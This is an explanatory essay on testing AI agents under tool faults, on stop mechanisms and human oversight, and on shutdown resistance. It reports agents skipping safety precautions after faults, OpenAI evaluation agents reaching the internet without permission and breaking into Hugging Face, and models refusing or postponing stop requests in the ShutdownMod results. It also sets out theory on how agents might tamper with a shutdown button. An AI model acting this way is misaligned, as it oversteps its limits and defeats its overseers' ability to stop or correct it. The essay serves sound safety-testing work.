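A fault injector is a program that sits between the harness and a tool. The harness sends its calls to the injector as if it were the tool, and the injector passes them on to the real tool or a test copy. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, describe one that handles each call in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and inputs.
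2. It consults a schedule to decide whether this call gets a fault, and which one.
3. It forwards the call and then delays or alters the reply, or it returns an error without forwarding anything.
4. It records what it did.

The fault schedule uses a seed, a starting number that reproduces the same random choices. Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because the model may make different tool calls. The schedule also sets how long each fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every later call to the tool, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

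Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund. The test's fault injector can block the request so that nobody gets paid, or it can let the payment provider pay and then withhold the reply. The agent sees the same timeout either way. Sending the request again is harmless if the first one was blocked, but if the provider has already paid, the customer gets two refunds. A test plan that only calls for "timeouts" may miss this more dangerous case.

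A stress test should include some faults that raise no error. The injector in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), for example, returns empty or incomplete data with a success code. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes one tool reply, keeps the others the same, and compares the result with a run without the fault, so that a change in behaviour can be traced to that fault.

When an agent acts on false data, the tester also needs to know whether the agent could have discovered the error in time. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one fault cancels a change to an airline booking but still reports success. The agent has evidence against that report in time only if it reads the booking again before replying to the customer. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but in only 17 of them did the evidence appear before the agent first used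 the information. A wrong payment by the refund agent breaks a limit whether or not the agent could have discovered the error in time, but the repair differs, because a better model won't help if the evidence never reaches it.

### Repeated runs, reworded tasks and injected faults

*ReliabilityBench* measures the probability, averaged over tasks, that an agent succeeds in all *k* of its attempts at a task. This score, written *R*(*k*, ε, λ), also depends on how heavily the tester rewords the task (ε) and how often tool calls go wrong (λ).

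Requiring an agent to succeed on every repeated attempt makes the score much stricter. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time (0.9²) and eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Attempts at the same task are often not independent, so the tester should run the repeated attempts rather than rely on this formula.

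The benchmark covers 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a pass rate of 96.9% under normal conditions. Rewording the tasks to include irrelevant details and corrections lowered this to 88.1%, and adding faults at λ = 0.2, where roughly 15% to 20% of calls fail, lowered it to 84.0%. A simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate one that also reviews its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

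The study is too small to rank individual faults. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, which make a tool refuse calls that come too often. With 80 runs for each fault, the difference is only four runs. The benchmark also covered only two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both available by December 2024, with at most two attempts per task. Its percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the score is still useful.

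*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It measured fault robustness as an agent's accuracy under faults divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. When faults were injected with a probability of 0.2, most models scored close to 1.

### Faults taken from real bug reports

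Iannillo and colleagues found that tool faults had a much larger effect than this when they used a different mix of faults. They collected bug reports and code changes from 1,774 public repositories for tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and had a model classify 57,240 discussion threads. They then injected faults in the same proportions as in those reports. About 91% of the faults are permanent, and the most common by far is a tool that returns an error every time. Wrong or unusable replies that raise no error make up 19% of the mix.

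The researchers ran 25 tasks with three harnesses and two sizes of the openly available model gpt-oss. A second model scored the results. Across 450 runs with faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Depending on the harness and model, 88% to 97% of runs still finished without timing out or crashing, so a monitor that detected only crashes would have missed most of the drop in performance.

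This result probably differs from that of Rabanser and colleagues largely because the faults are different. An agent can often overcome an occasional error by trying again, but retrying won't fix a tool that stays broken. The mix of faults may also overstate the share of permanent ones, because people are more likely to report a problem they can reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile, and it does not estimate how often tools fail.

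With faults present, the model with 120 billion parameters (learned numbers) kept about the same share of its normal score as the version with 20 billion. It finished fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%, but that gap could be chance. The margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either size, and both models come from one family. The study gives buyers no reason to assume that a bigger model will make an agent more tolerant of faults, but it doesn't show that size never helps.

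In about 12% of the runs meant to include a fault, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. One agent converted every unit from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Without that 12% of runs, the average drop in score is 67% rather than 60%. A stress test therefore needs the fault injector's log as well as the result, to confirm that the stress reached the agent.

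### Messages lost between agents

The refund agent also depends on messages to its two sub-agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercepted messages in teams of agents working on 100 tasks, from online shopping to software repair. They successfully applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

Failures were harder to notice when a message arrived incomplete than when it never arrived. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived. A lost message leaves the next agent waiting, but an incomplete one can look normal. If the refund agent's handoff loses the line "customer has already received $60", the sub-agent still has a valid order number and a plausible claim. The harness could catch the omission by rejecting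 any handoff that lacks a required field.

The arrangement of the agents affected success more than the choice of model did. Teams with a single route for evidence succeeded in about 3% of faulted runs, compared with 53.0% for teams with a second route that carried the evidence directly to the deciding agent. Adding that route turned 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs into successes in a matched comparison, while changing the model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

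Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the second route carried a copy of the message made before the injector acted on it. The second route made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the routes divided, so a spare route helps the shop only if the same fault can't damage both.

### Why a completed task can still be unsafe

Most of these studies measure whether the agent completed its task. *ReliabilityBench* describes a travel check that looks only for the right flight and passenger, so the check could miss a second booking.

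*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) required agents to take a precaution before each sensitive action, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it, and then made the service that provided the precaution fail. In 50 of the 496 faulted runs that ended normally, the agent dropped the precaution after the fault and carried on. It still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that scored only task completion would pass most of these unsafe runs.

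Agents also skipped a precaution in 84 of the 251 fault-free runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a precaution after a fault, but in the 36 runs where the injector targeted the protective service, the model skipped the precaution from the start in 25. A tester who looked only for changes caused by the fault would call that model robust. A ratio of accuracy with and without faults has the same weakness, since an agent that fails half its tasks in both conditions gets a perfect score of 1.

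Some models dropped their precautions more often when the stress lasted longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

Ma and colleagues count a task as a "protected completion" only if the agent finished it with every precaution in place. In a later experiment, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks under service failures, but only 7 were protected completions. When the harness blocked unprotected actions, the researchers saw no breach in 576 scheduled runs. With blocking alone, however, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks. It completed 21 of 33 when the harness also pointed it to a safe alternative.

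Tests should also count safety breaches separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Instead, they report how often agents break a rule and how serious the breaches are. On customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach, although the researchers relied on a model to judge them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) also separates attempted from completed breaches. If the refund agent requests $120 on a $100 order and the harness blocks the request, the attempt shows that only the harness prevented a loss.

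### Measuring a degraded mode

An agent that switches to degraded mode under severe stress is behaving correctly. *LCO* (2026) scores agents similarly, allowing them to skip an unsafe step and notify the user, provided they complete the other steps correctly.

Agents can make the switch too early or fail to make it at all. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that gave up after a single failed lookup and others that took irreversible actions without asking for confirmation. A test needs both ordinary and severe conditions to find both errors. The results below are invented and cover 50 runs with a 10-minute outage and 50 with a working provider.

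| Measure | Example result |
|---|---|
| Limits breached, attempted and completed | 6 double refunds attempted, 1 paid |
| Missed entries: severe conditions, but no degraded mode | 4 of 50 outages |
| False entries: degraded mode in ordinary conditions | 3 of 50 healthy runs |
| Entry delay: from the start of the fault to the last new request | 34 seconds on average |
| Recovery time: from the end of the fault to normal service | 5 minutes on average |
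| Breaches during recovery | 2 refunds paid again from the backlog |

The shop's limits forbid new refund requests when the provider takes 30 seconds or more to answer, but the agent can't detect such a delay until the 30 seconds have passed. During that time, it sends 15 more requests, worth $600 in total. To fix this, the shop needs to set a maximum entry delay or use an earlier warning.

The number of unanswered requests could serve as a warning. At 30 requests a minute and 8 seconds per reply, about four are waiting at any time. A limit of five would detect an outage quickly but would probably cause false entries whenever the provider was merely slow. A limit of eight would cause fewer false entries but take about 16 seconds to reach in a complete outage.

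Recovery needs its own test because the agent may send its backlogged requests before it knows which ones the provider has already paid. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns against this kind of blind retry. With an intermittent fault, such as a provider that works for one minute and fails for the next, the tester can see whether the agent waits for stable service or keeps switching modes.

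### Sending the stop signal during a fault

The test result can depend on when the tester sends the stop signal. Suppose that from 16:00:00 the provider takes 30 seconds to pay each refund, and the tester sends the stop signal at 16:00:10. A refund the agent requested at 16:00:08 would be paid at 16:00:38, past the 20-second deadline, unless the request expired first.

An agent could pass a test that sends the stop signal at 16:05 even if the stop doesn't work. By then, a well-behaved agent has entered degraded mode and its earlier requests have cleared, so the ledger shows no new activity either way. The control run, which has the same fault but no stop signal, would reveal the problem because its ledger would also show no new activity. The tester should send the signal soon after the fault begins and, in another test, just after the provider recovers, when the agent is working through its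 backlog.

The injector can time the stop signal more precisely than a person could, because every call passes through it. It could send the signal just after forwarding a refund request, or after the provider has paid the refund but before the agent has updated the order record. It could also discard the message that tells a sub-agent to halt. A stop that depends on that message would then fail, even if it had always worked on a healthy network.

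Testers can also use the control runs to find false stops, in which the agent halts completely during a fault even though nobody has sent a signal and conditions didn't warrant a halt.

### Choosing combinations

Even a short list of conditions has too many combinations to test them all. Four factors with three settings each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Observing each one for 24 hours on a single test copy of the shop would take almost three months, not counting control runs.

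Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests to nine here by requiring only that every pair of settings appear at least once. In the table, "incomplete" and "lost" apply to one message in five.

| Test | Provider's reply time | Messages to sub-agents | Claims per minute | Moment of the stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Complete | 30 | Request unanswered |
| 2 | 1 second | Incomplete | 60 | Refund paid but not recorded |
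| 3 | 1 second | Lost | 120 | Handoff to a sub-agent under way |
| 4 | 8 seconds | Complete | 60 | Handoff to a sub-agent under way |
| 5 | 8 seconds | Incomplete | 120 | Request unanswered |
| 6 | 8 seconds | Lost | 30 | Refund paid but not recorded |
| 7 | 30 seconds | Complete | 120 | Refund paid but not recorded |
| 8 | 30 seconds | Incomplete | 30 | Handoff to a sub-agent under way |
| 9 | 30 seconds | Lost | 60 | Request unanswered |

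Testing every pair of settings works well if one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. The nine tests cover all 54 pairs but only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three, so they could miss a failure that occurs only when the provider is slow, the load is heavy and a request goes unanswered.

The tester should add such a combination by hand when one cause can produce all of its conditions. For example, a slow provider leaves requests unanswered, the harness resends them, and the resent requests add to the load. None of the nine tests combines 30-second replies, 120 claims a minute and a stop while a request is unanswered, although all three could easily happen together at the shop.

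The tester can then raise the intensity until the agent breaks a limit. *ReliabilityBench* uses the term "critical threshold" for the point where the score drops below an acceptable level. If the refund agent handles replies that take 30 seconds but starts paying customers twice at 32 seconds, it has passed the specified test by a narrow margin.

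## Who or what triggers the stop, and what incidents show

The shop's 20-second deadline starts when a manager presses stop or an automatic rule fires, but by then the agent may have been paying wrong refunds for some time. The full delay also includes the time it takes to notice the fault and decide to stop. In the earlier estimate, an alarm takes two minutes to reach the manager, and she takes two more to decide. With a 20-second stop, the shop could lose $5,200, only $400 of it after she presses the button.

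A tester who presses the button and times the last refund measures only the execution. Halving that time would save the shop at most $200, while halving the alarm delay would save $1,200. To measure the full delay, the tester has to cause a fault, start the clock at the first wrong refund, and leave the rest to the shop's alarms and staff. (A test of the button alone would not have revealed that Knight Capital's staff ignored their warning emails.)

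### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger adds almost no decision time, because someone chose the conditions for stopping when they wrote the rule. It still has to detect the fault, which depends on what it measures.

The refund agent normally pays out $72,000 an hour, so the shop might set a spending limit of $80,000 an hour. If a fault doubled the refund rate at the start of an hour, the agent would take 33 minutes to reach the limit. If it paid the wrong customers at its usual rate, it would never reach the limit. An error-rate trigger, which counts failed tool calls, would catch a provider outage quickly but miss a failure that produces no errors.

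A trigger can also fire the first time the agent breaks a rule, for example when the refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid. Such a trigger needs no threshold because no valid refund breaks the rule, though an incorrect order record could still cause a false stop.

Most other warning signs also appear in ordinary work, so the shop has to choose how many to tolerate. A lower threshold reduces missed stops, where a fault warrants a halt but nothing triggers it, but causes more false stops. For example, the shop has a rule on repeat refunds, which are refunds on an order that has already had one. Some of these are legitimate, because a customer may return two items in separate parcels.

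Suppose that one refund in 100 is normally a repeat. At 30 refunds a minute, that gives an average of 3 repeats in ten minutes. A fault then makes the harness resend some requests, and the average rises to 15. If repeats occur independently of one another, their number *N* follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least *k* repeats in ten minutes is:

*P*(*N* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ λⁱ *e*^(−λ) / *i*!, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1

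Here λ is the average, which is 3 in ordinary work and 15 during the fault. The table shows the formula's results for successive ten-minute periods, day and night.

| Repeats in ten minutes that trigger a stop | False stops in ordinary work | Faults missed in the first ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 a day | 0.3% |
| 8 | 12 a week | 1.8% |
| 10 | About 1 a week | 7.0% |
| 12 | About 1 in 14 weeks | 18.5% |

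At a threshold of 12, the rule initially misses nearly one fault in five. But ten minutes of this fault costs the shop only about 12 extra refunds, or $480, and the rule could still catch it in the next ten minutes. The shop could reasonably accept that risk in exchange for far fewer false stops. The higher threshold would also do little harm in a severe fault. If the harness resent every request, half of all refunds would be repeats, and the count would reach 12 in 48 seconds.

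False stops also affect how people respond to real ones. If the fault occurs once a month, a threshold of 10 produces about five false stops for every real one. A manager who has restarted the agent after five false stops may not check the sixth carefully. The shop could instead use two thresholds, so that 8 repeats put the agent into degraded mode and 12 stop it. Most false alarms would then only delay refunds until a person released them.

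But repeats may not be independent. After a holiday, many customers might send back second parcels at once, so the shop should check the false-stop rate against its own records before relying on the formula. The tester can check the trigger by injecting repeats into a test copy that has no others. The agent should keep running after 11 repeats and stop at 12.

### Testing the person on duty

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two broad ways to test whether people can oversee an AI system. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while the tester records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and correctly override wrong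 decisions.

Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can satisfy a checklist and still have ineffective oversight. Empirical tests give better evidence, but they need people with experience of human studies, and the results may not apply in another setting. As one option, they suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test where the answers are unclear. Their position paper includes no trials of its own, so it gives no figures for how quickly or how well people decide.

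For the shop, an empirical test could be an unannounced drill. The tester makes the agent send refunds to the wrong accounts, all of which the shop controls, and tells nobody on duty. The rule on repeat refunds would not catch this fault, so a person has to. The tester records when the first wrong refund went out, when the alarm reached someone, when the stop signal was sent, and when the last refund went out. A manager who knew about the drill would already be watching for a fault, so the time taken to notice it would mean little.

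The drill results below are invented. The losses are what a real fault would cost if every refund after it were wrong.

| Conditions | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to execute | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday afternoon, manager at her desk | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 seconds | $5,200 |
| Weekday afternoon, manager cannot open the ledger | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 20 seconds | $13,600 |
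| Saturday night, alarm reaches an engineer who may not press stop | 6 minutes | 25 minutes | 20 seconds | $37,600 |

The stop took 20 seconds every time, but only the first drill stayed within the shop's $6,000 limit. In the second, the manager lacked the evidence she needed to stop the agent. On Saturday night, the engineer had the evidence but had to find one of the three named managers to authorize the stop. A faster button would not have helped in either case. The shop could give the manager a second way to see the ledger, and let the engineer on duty press stop while leaving the restart to a manager.

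Drills can also test judgement. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Langer and colleagues note how hard it is to turn such psychological requirements into tests. The shop could measure part of it by having the agent report "All refunds valid" in half of the drills. If managers stop the agent later or less often when they see that message, they are trusting the message too much. Some drills should simulate a busy afternoon with no fault, because otherwise a manager who pressed stop at every alarm would get a perfect score.

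Another approach is to make the agent stop unless someone acts. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. If the refund agent needed a manager's permission every five minutes, it would halt when nobody was watching, but it would also stop needlessly whenever a manager was away from her desk. Perez cautions that such a scheme depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence, and a manager who renews out of habit would provide no protection.

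The shop could also make the delay less harmful. Perez suggests that the law could require a set waiting period before certain actions become final. If the provider held each refund for five minutes, the shop could cancel all the wrong ones in the first drill, where the agent stopped after 4 minutes and 20 seconds, but it would still lose money in the other two drills.

### How often people stopped harmful AI

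Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents using rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez wrote the rules for resolving disagreements between the models after previewing 200 incidents, but registered them before applying them to the full set.

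Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. The 972 therefore include a 2016 case in which a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days.

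Companies and other private bodies triggered 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is the closest match to the shop's automatic rule.

Perez also considered whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems, and found no case where a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. The remaining 632 cases lacked either the technology to stop the system or the legal or institutional authority to use it.

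| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The missing element also varied with autonomy. Authority was missing in 87% of these cases among systems that were not agents, but in only 14% among agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Agentic systems usually lacked the technology instead. Most of them were vehicles and robots, and only 6 of the 30 that lacked the technology were software agents, so the result is weak evidence about systems like the refund agent.

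Systems with more autonomy were more likely to stop. 18% of systems that were not agents stopped, compared with 23% of those that assist a human decision and 32% of agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines pose greater risks. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop or correction. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

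The 80% figure covers only incidents in the database, which collects things that went wrong. If an organization stopped its agent before any harm occurred, the event would probably never appear there, so the figure is not a general failure rate for stops. Within the database, though, it seems fairly robust. It was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and it rises to about 86% if the disputed cases are coded the other way.

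The findings about what was missing are less secure. The models agreed on the stop itself in about 80% of incidents, but on whether one was feasible in only about 60%. In 273 of the 972 cases without a stop, they disagreed over whether a stop had been available or merely possible. Perez called it available by default, so the 340 unused stops may be an overcount. The coding rules also treated deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a problem of missing legal authority, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases in that group. The split would be very different if these cases were coded as mainly a technical problem, on the view that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance.

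The autonomy labels were among the least reliable. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5, so agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. The study gives no stopping times, so it can't show whether noticing the problem, deciding to stop or carrying out the stop caused most of the delay. Two cases from 2026 have better records of when people acted.

### June 2026: a stop that was too wide

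At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Perez cites a news headline that put the company's deadline at 90 minutes.

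The stop was fast but too broad, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign locations would not have been enough, since some of the people the order covered were in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies had also built the models into internal tools and agents, so checking who logged in would not have covered every use. For American users, whom the order did not cover, this was a false stop. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

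Anthropic also disputed the need for the order. The government pointed to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards but published no specific finding. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent legal process. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the stop was warranted, but the scope problem would remain either way.

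A scope test could reveal the same problem at the shop. Suppose the payment provider reports fraud at one bank and asks the shop to halt refunds on that bank's cards. If the harness can't tell which bank issued a card, the shop would have to stop all 1,800 refunds an hour. The kill-switch bill would require the ability to suspend a particular user, but that would help only if the company knew which users an order covered.

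### July 2026: a stop that came late

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No stop recorded |
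| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which staff traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that a stop was not required |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage, and evidence of a serious compromise | Took the affected system offline, then resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | Blocked the evaluation from running at all |
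| 25 July | No new alert recorded | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI's monitoring detected a problem on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but the staff who investigated decided not to trigger a stop. The alarm and the stop mechanism could both have passed a test that day, because the failure was in the staff's decision not to use the stop mechanism. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI more mildly acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision was probably harder than it looks now, because agents in a cyber evaluation are meant to attack things, and staff had to judge whether these agents had gone beyond their task.

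According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge on 5 July also did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. They shut down the affected system within the day but allowed the evaluations to resume two days later. A restart rule like the shop's, which requires a named manager to record the cause first, might have led the company to combine the two groups' evidence.

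Carrying out the shutdown also took time. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems with much less information. An automated system that uses a language model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then removed the intruder's access and replaced the affected credentials. The company still did not know which model was behind the agents when it published this account on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

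The disclosure gives no clock times, so it isn't possible to tell how much of Hugging Face's delays came from noticing the intrusion, deciding what to do, or doing it. But the intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An unannounced drill on a Saturday night would test whether alerts arrive that quickly.

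The payment provider could likewise freeze the shop's refunds without knowing which sub-agent was at fault. This kind of stop protects only the system that applies it. After Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI's agents kept running and targeted OpenAI's own networks until 19 July.

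## Whether the model obeys a stop signal

A stop signal may reach the refund agent as a message that the model has to read and act on. The shop can't assume that the model will obey, because an agent can usually do more towards its goal by continuing to run. If its task is to settle claims, stopping would leave claims unsettled, so the model may ignore the signal even if it has no fear of being switched off.

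*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts agents whose goals could affect whether they shut down with MuZero, a game-playing program. MuZero's goals make no difference because it doesn't know that people can switch it off and couldn't stop them. An agent that can send messages, copy files and run code might know that people can switch it off and might be able to stop them.

However, continuing to run does not serve every combination of goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may also value people's wishes, which could outweigh the benefit of continuing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a mathematical version of the argument, objecting that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. Theory therefore gives a reason to test for resistance,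 but it can't predict how often a particular model will resist. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some models interfered with shutdown to finish a task, although Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task.

### What an agent learns from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. In another setting, an agent might instead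 learn to disable its shutdown button.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if, after enough learning, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, has this property. Q-learning values an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so being forced to do something else does not lower the action's estimated value. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid interruptions, but a small change corrects this.

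The proof assumes that the designers chose the right reward and that the agent can reach every situation from every other. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. The agent can't do that if the button always works, so early in learning it must sometimes ignore the button. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works at most 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation, and at most 99% after 10,000. A shop could accept a button this unreliable only in a test copy where no money moves.

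Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that is too powerful for any real computer to run. This agent learns to act well in any predictable environment that a computer could simulate. Even a very capable learner therefore need not learn to resist interruption. They leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, which include common ways of training language models. A language model may also know what a stop button does from its training text, before anyone has interrupted it.

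### When an agent would tamper with the button

Thornley considers an agent that has finished training and can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can try to prevent a press, try to cause one, or do neither.

Suppose the refund agent expects a 10% chance that the manager will press stop in the next hour. By leaving an odd pattern out of its report, it could lower the chance to 2%, and by exaggerating the pattern, it could raise it to 50%. Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably choose the 2%, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will choose the 50%. (The second agent would cause a false stop.)

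The theorem assumes that the agent's choice changes only the chance of a press, and that the agent meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours a higher chance of a prospect it likes better.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between prospects it likes equally.
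- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

To be useful, an agent has to distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, and the second theorem suggests that such an agent will often prefer one state of the button to the other. According to the third theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. Perez notes that the qualities that make an agent useful can therefore strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

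Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who can be sure that an agent won't tamper with the button only if it violates at least one of the conditions. The theorems do not show that every useful agent will resist shutdown, but it is hard to find a condition that a useful agent can learn to violate and whose violation would help. A quick look found none that clearly met both requirements.

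Thorstad argues that a person's request to stop changes the situation, because it is evidence that something is wrong. If the refund agent's goal is to pay the right customers, and it concludes from the manager's order that most of its recent refunds were wrong, stopping serves that goal. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also violate the sixth condition, because it would mind disobeying. This seems right for an agent that trusts the manager's judgement. But an agent that was confident the manager had made a mistake could still carry on, and the shop needs the stop to work in that case too.

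Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive to resist shutdown by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple game, such an agent collects coins efficiently but chooses at random whether to extend its playing time. Thorstad objects that it still chooses at random when a longer game would offer far more coins, and calls this loss of performance a "safety tax". The shop might accept this loss, since it is the manager's job to decide how long the refund agent runs.

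### Inserting a stop request into recorded work

Theory can't supply a failure rate for a particular model, so a tester has to send it stop requests and count. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, a study that Thornley also worked on, describe a way to do this with almost any recorded task. It has three steps:

1. Record an agent at work, or take an existing recording.
2. Cut the recording at a chosen point and keep everything before the cut.
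3. Insert a stop request there, give the history to the model under test, and score its reply.

The model also needs a way to tell a genuine request from a fake, so the test program adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Before the request arrives, the model receives a short fingerprint of the matching public key. It can then ask the test program to check the signature or respond without checking. The three formal responses are to stop, postpone or refuse.

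Postponing, refusing and issuing another task command all count as non-compliance. An empty or malformed reply that contains no task command counts as no decision.

The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three datasets. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs to fix in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-chat of recordings of developers working with a coding agent. They planned 63,000 tests, using six differently worded requests at ten points in each task. The requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the budget was nearly spent.

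| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These are rates of non-compliance. Each model's figure is based on roughly 3,000 replies, so a zero means only that nobody saw a failure in that many attempts. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 13 times its rate on SWE-bench, so a buyer who had seen only the SWE-bench result would have badly underestimated the risk. The datasets used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

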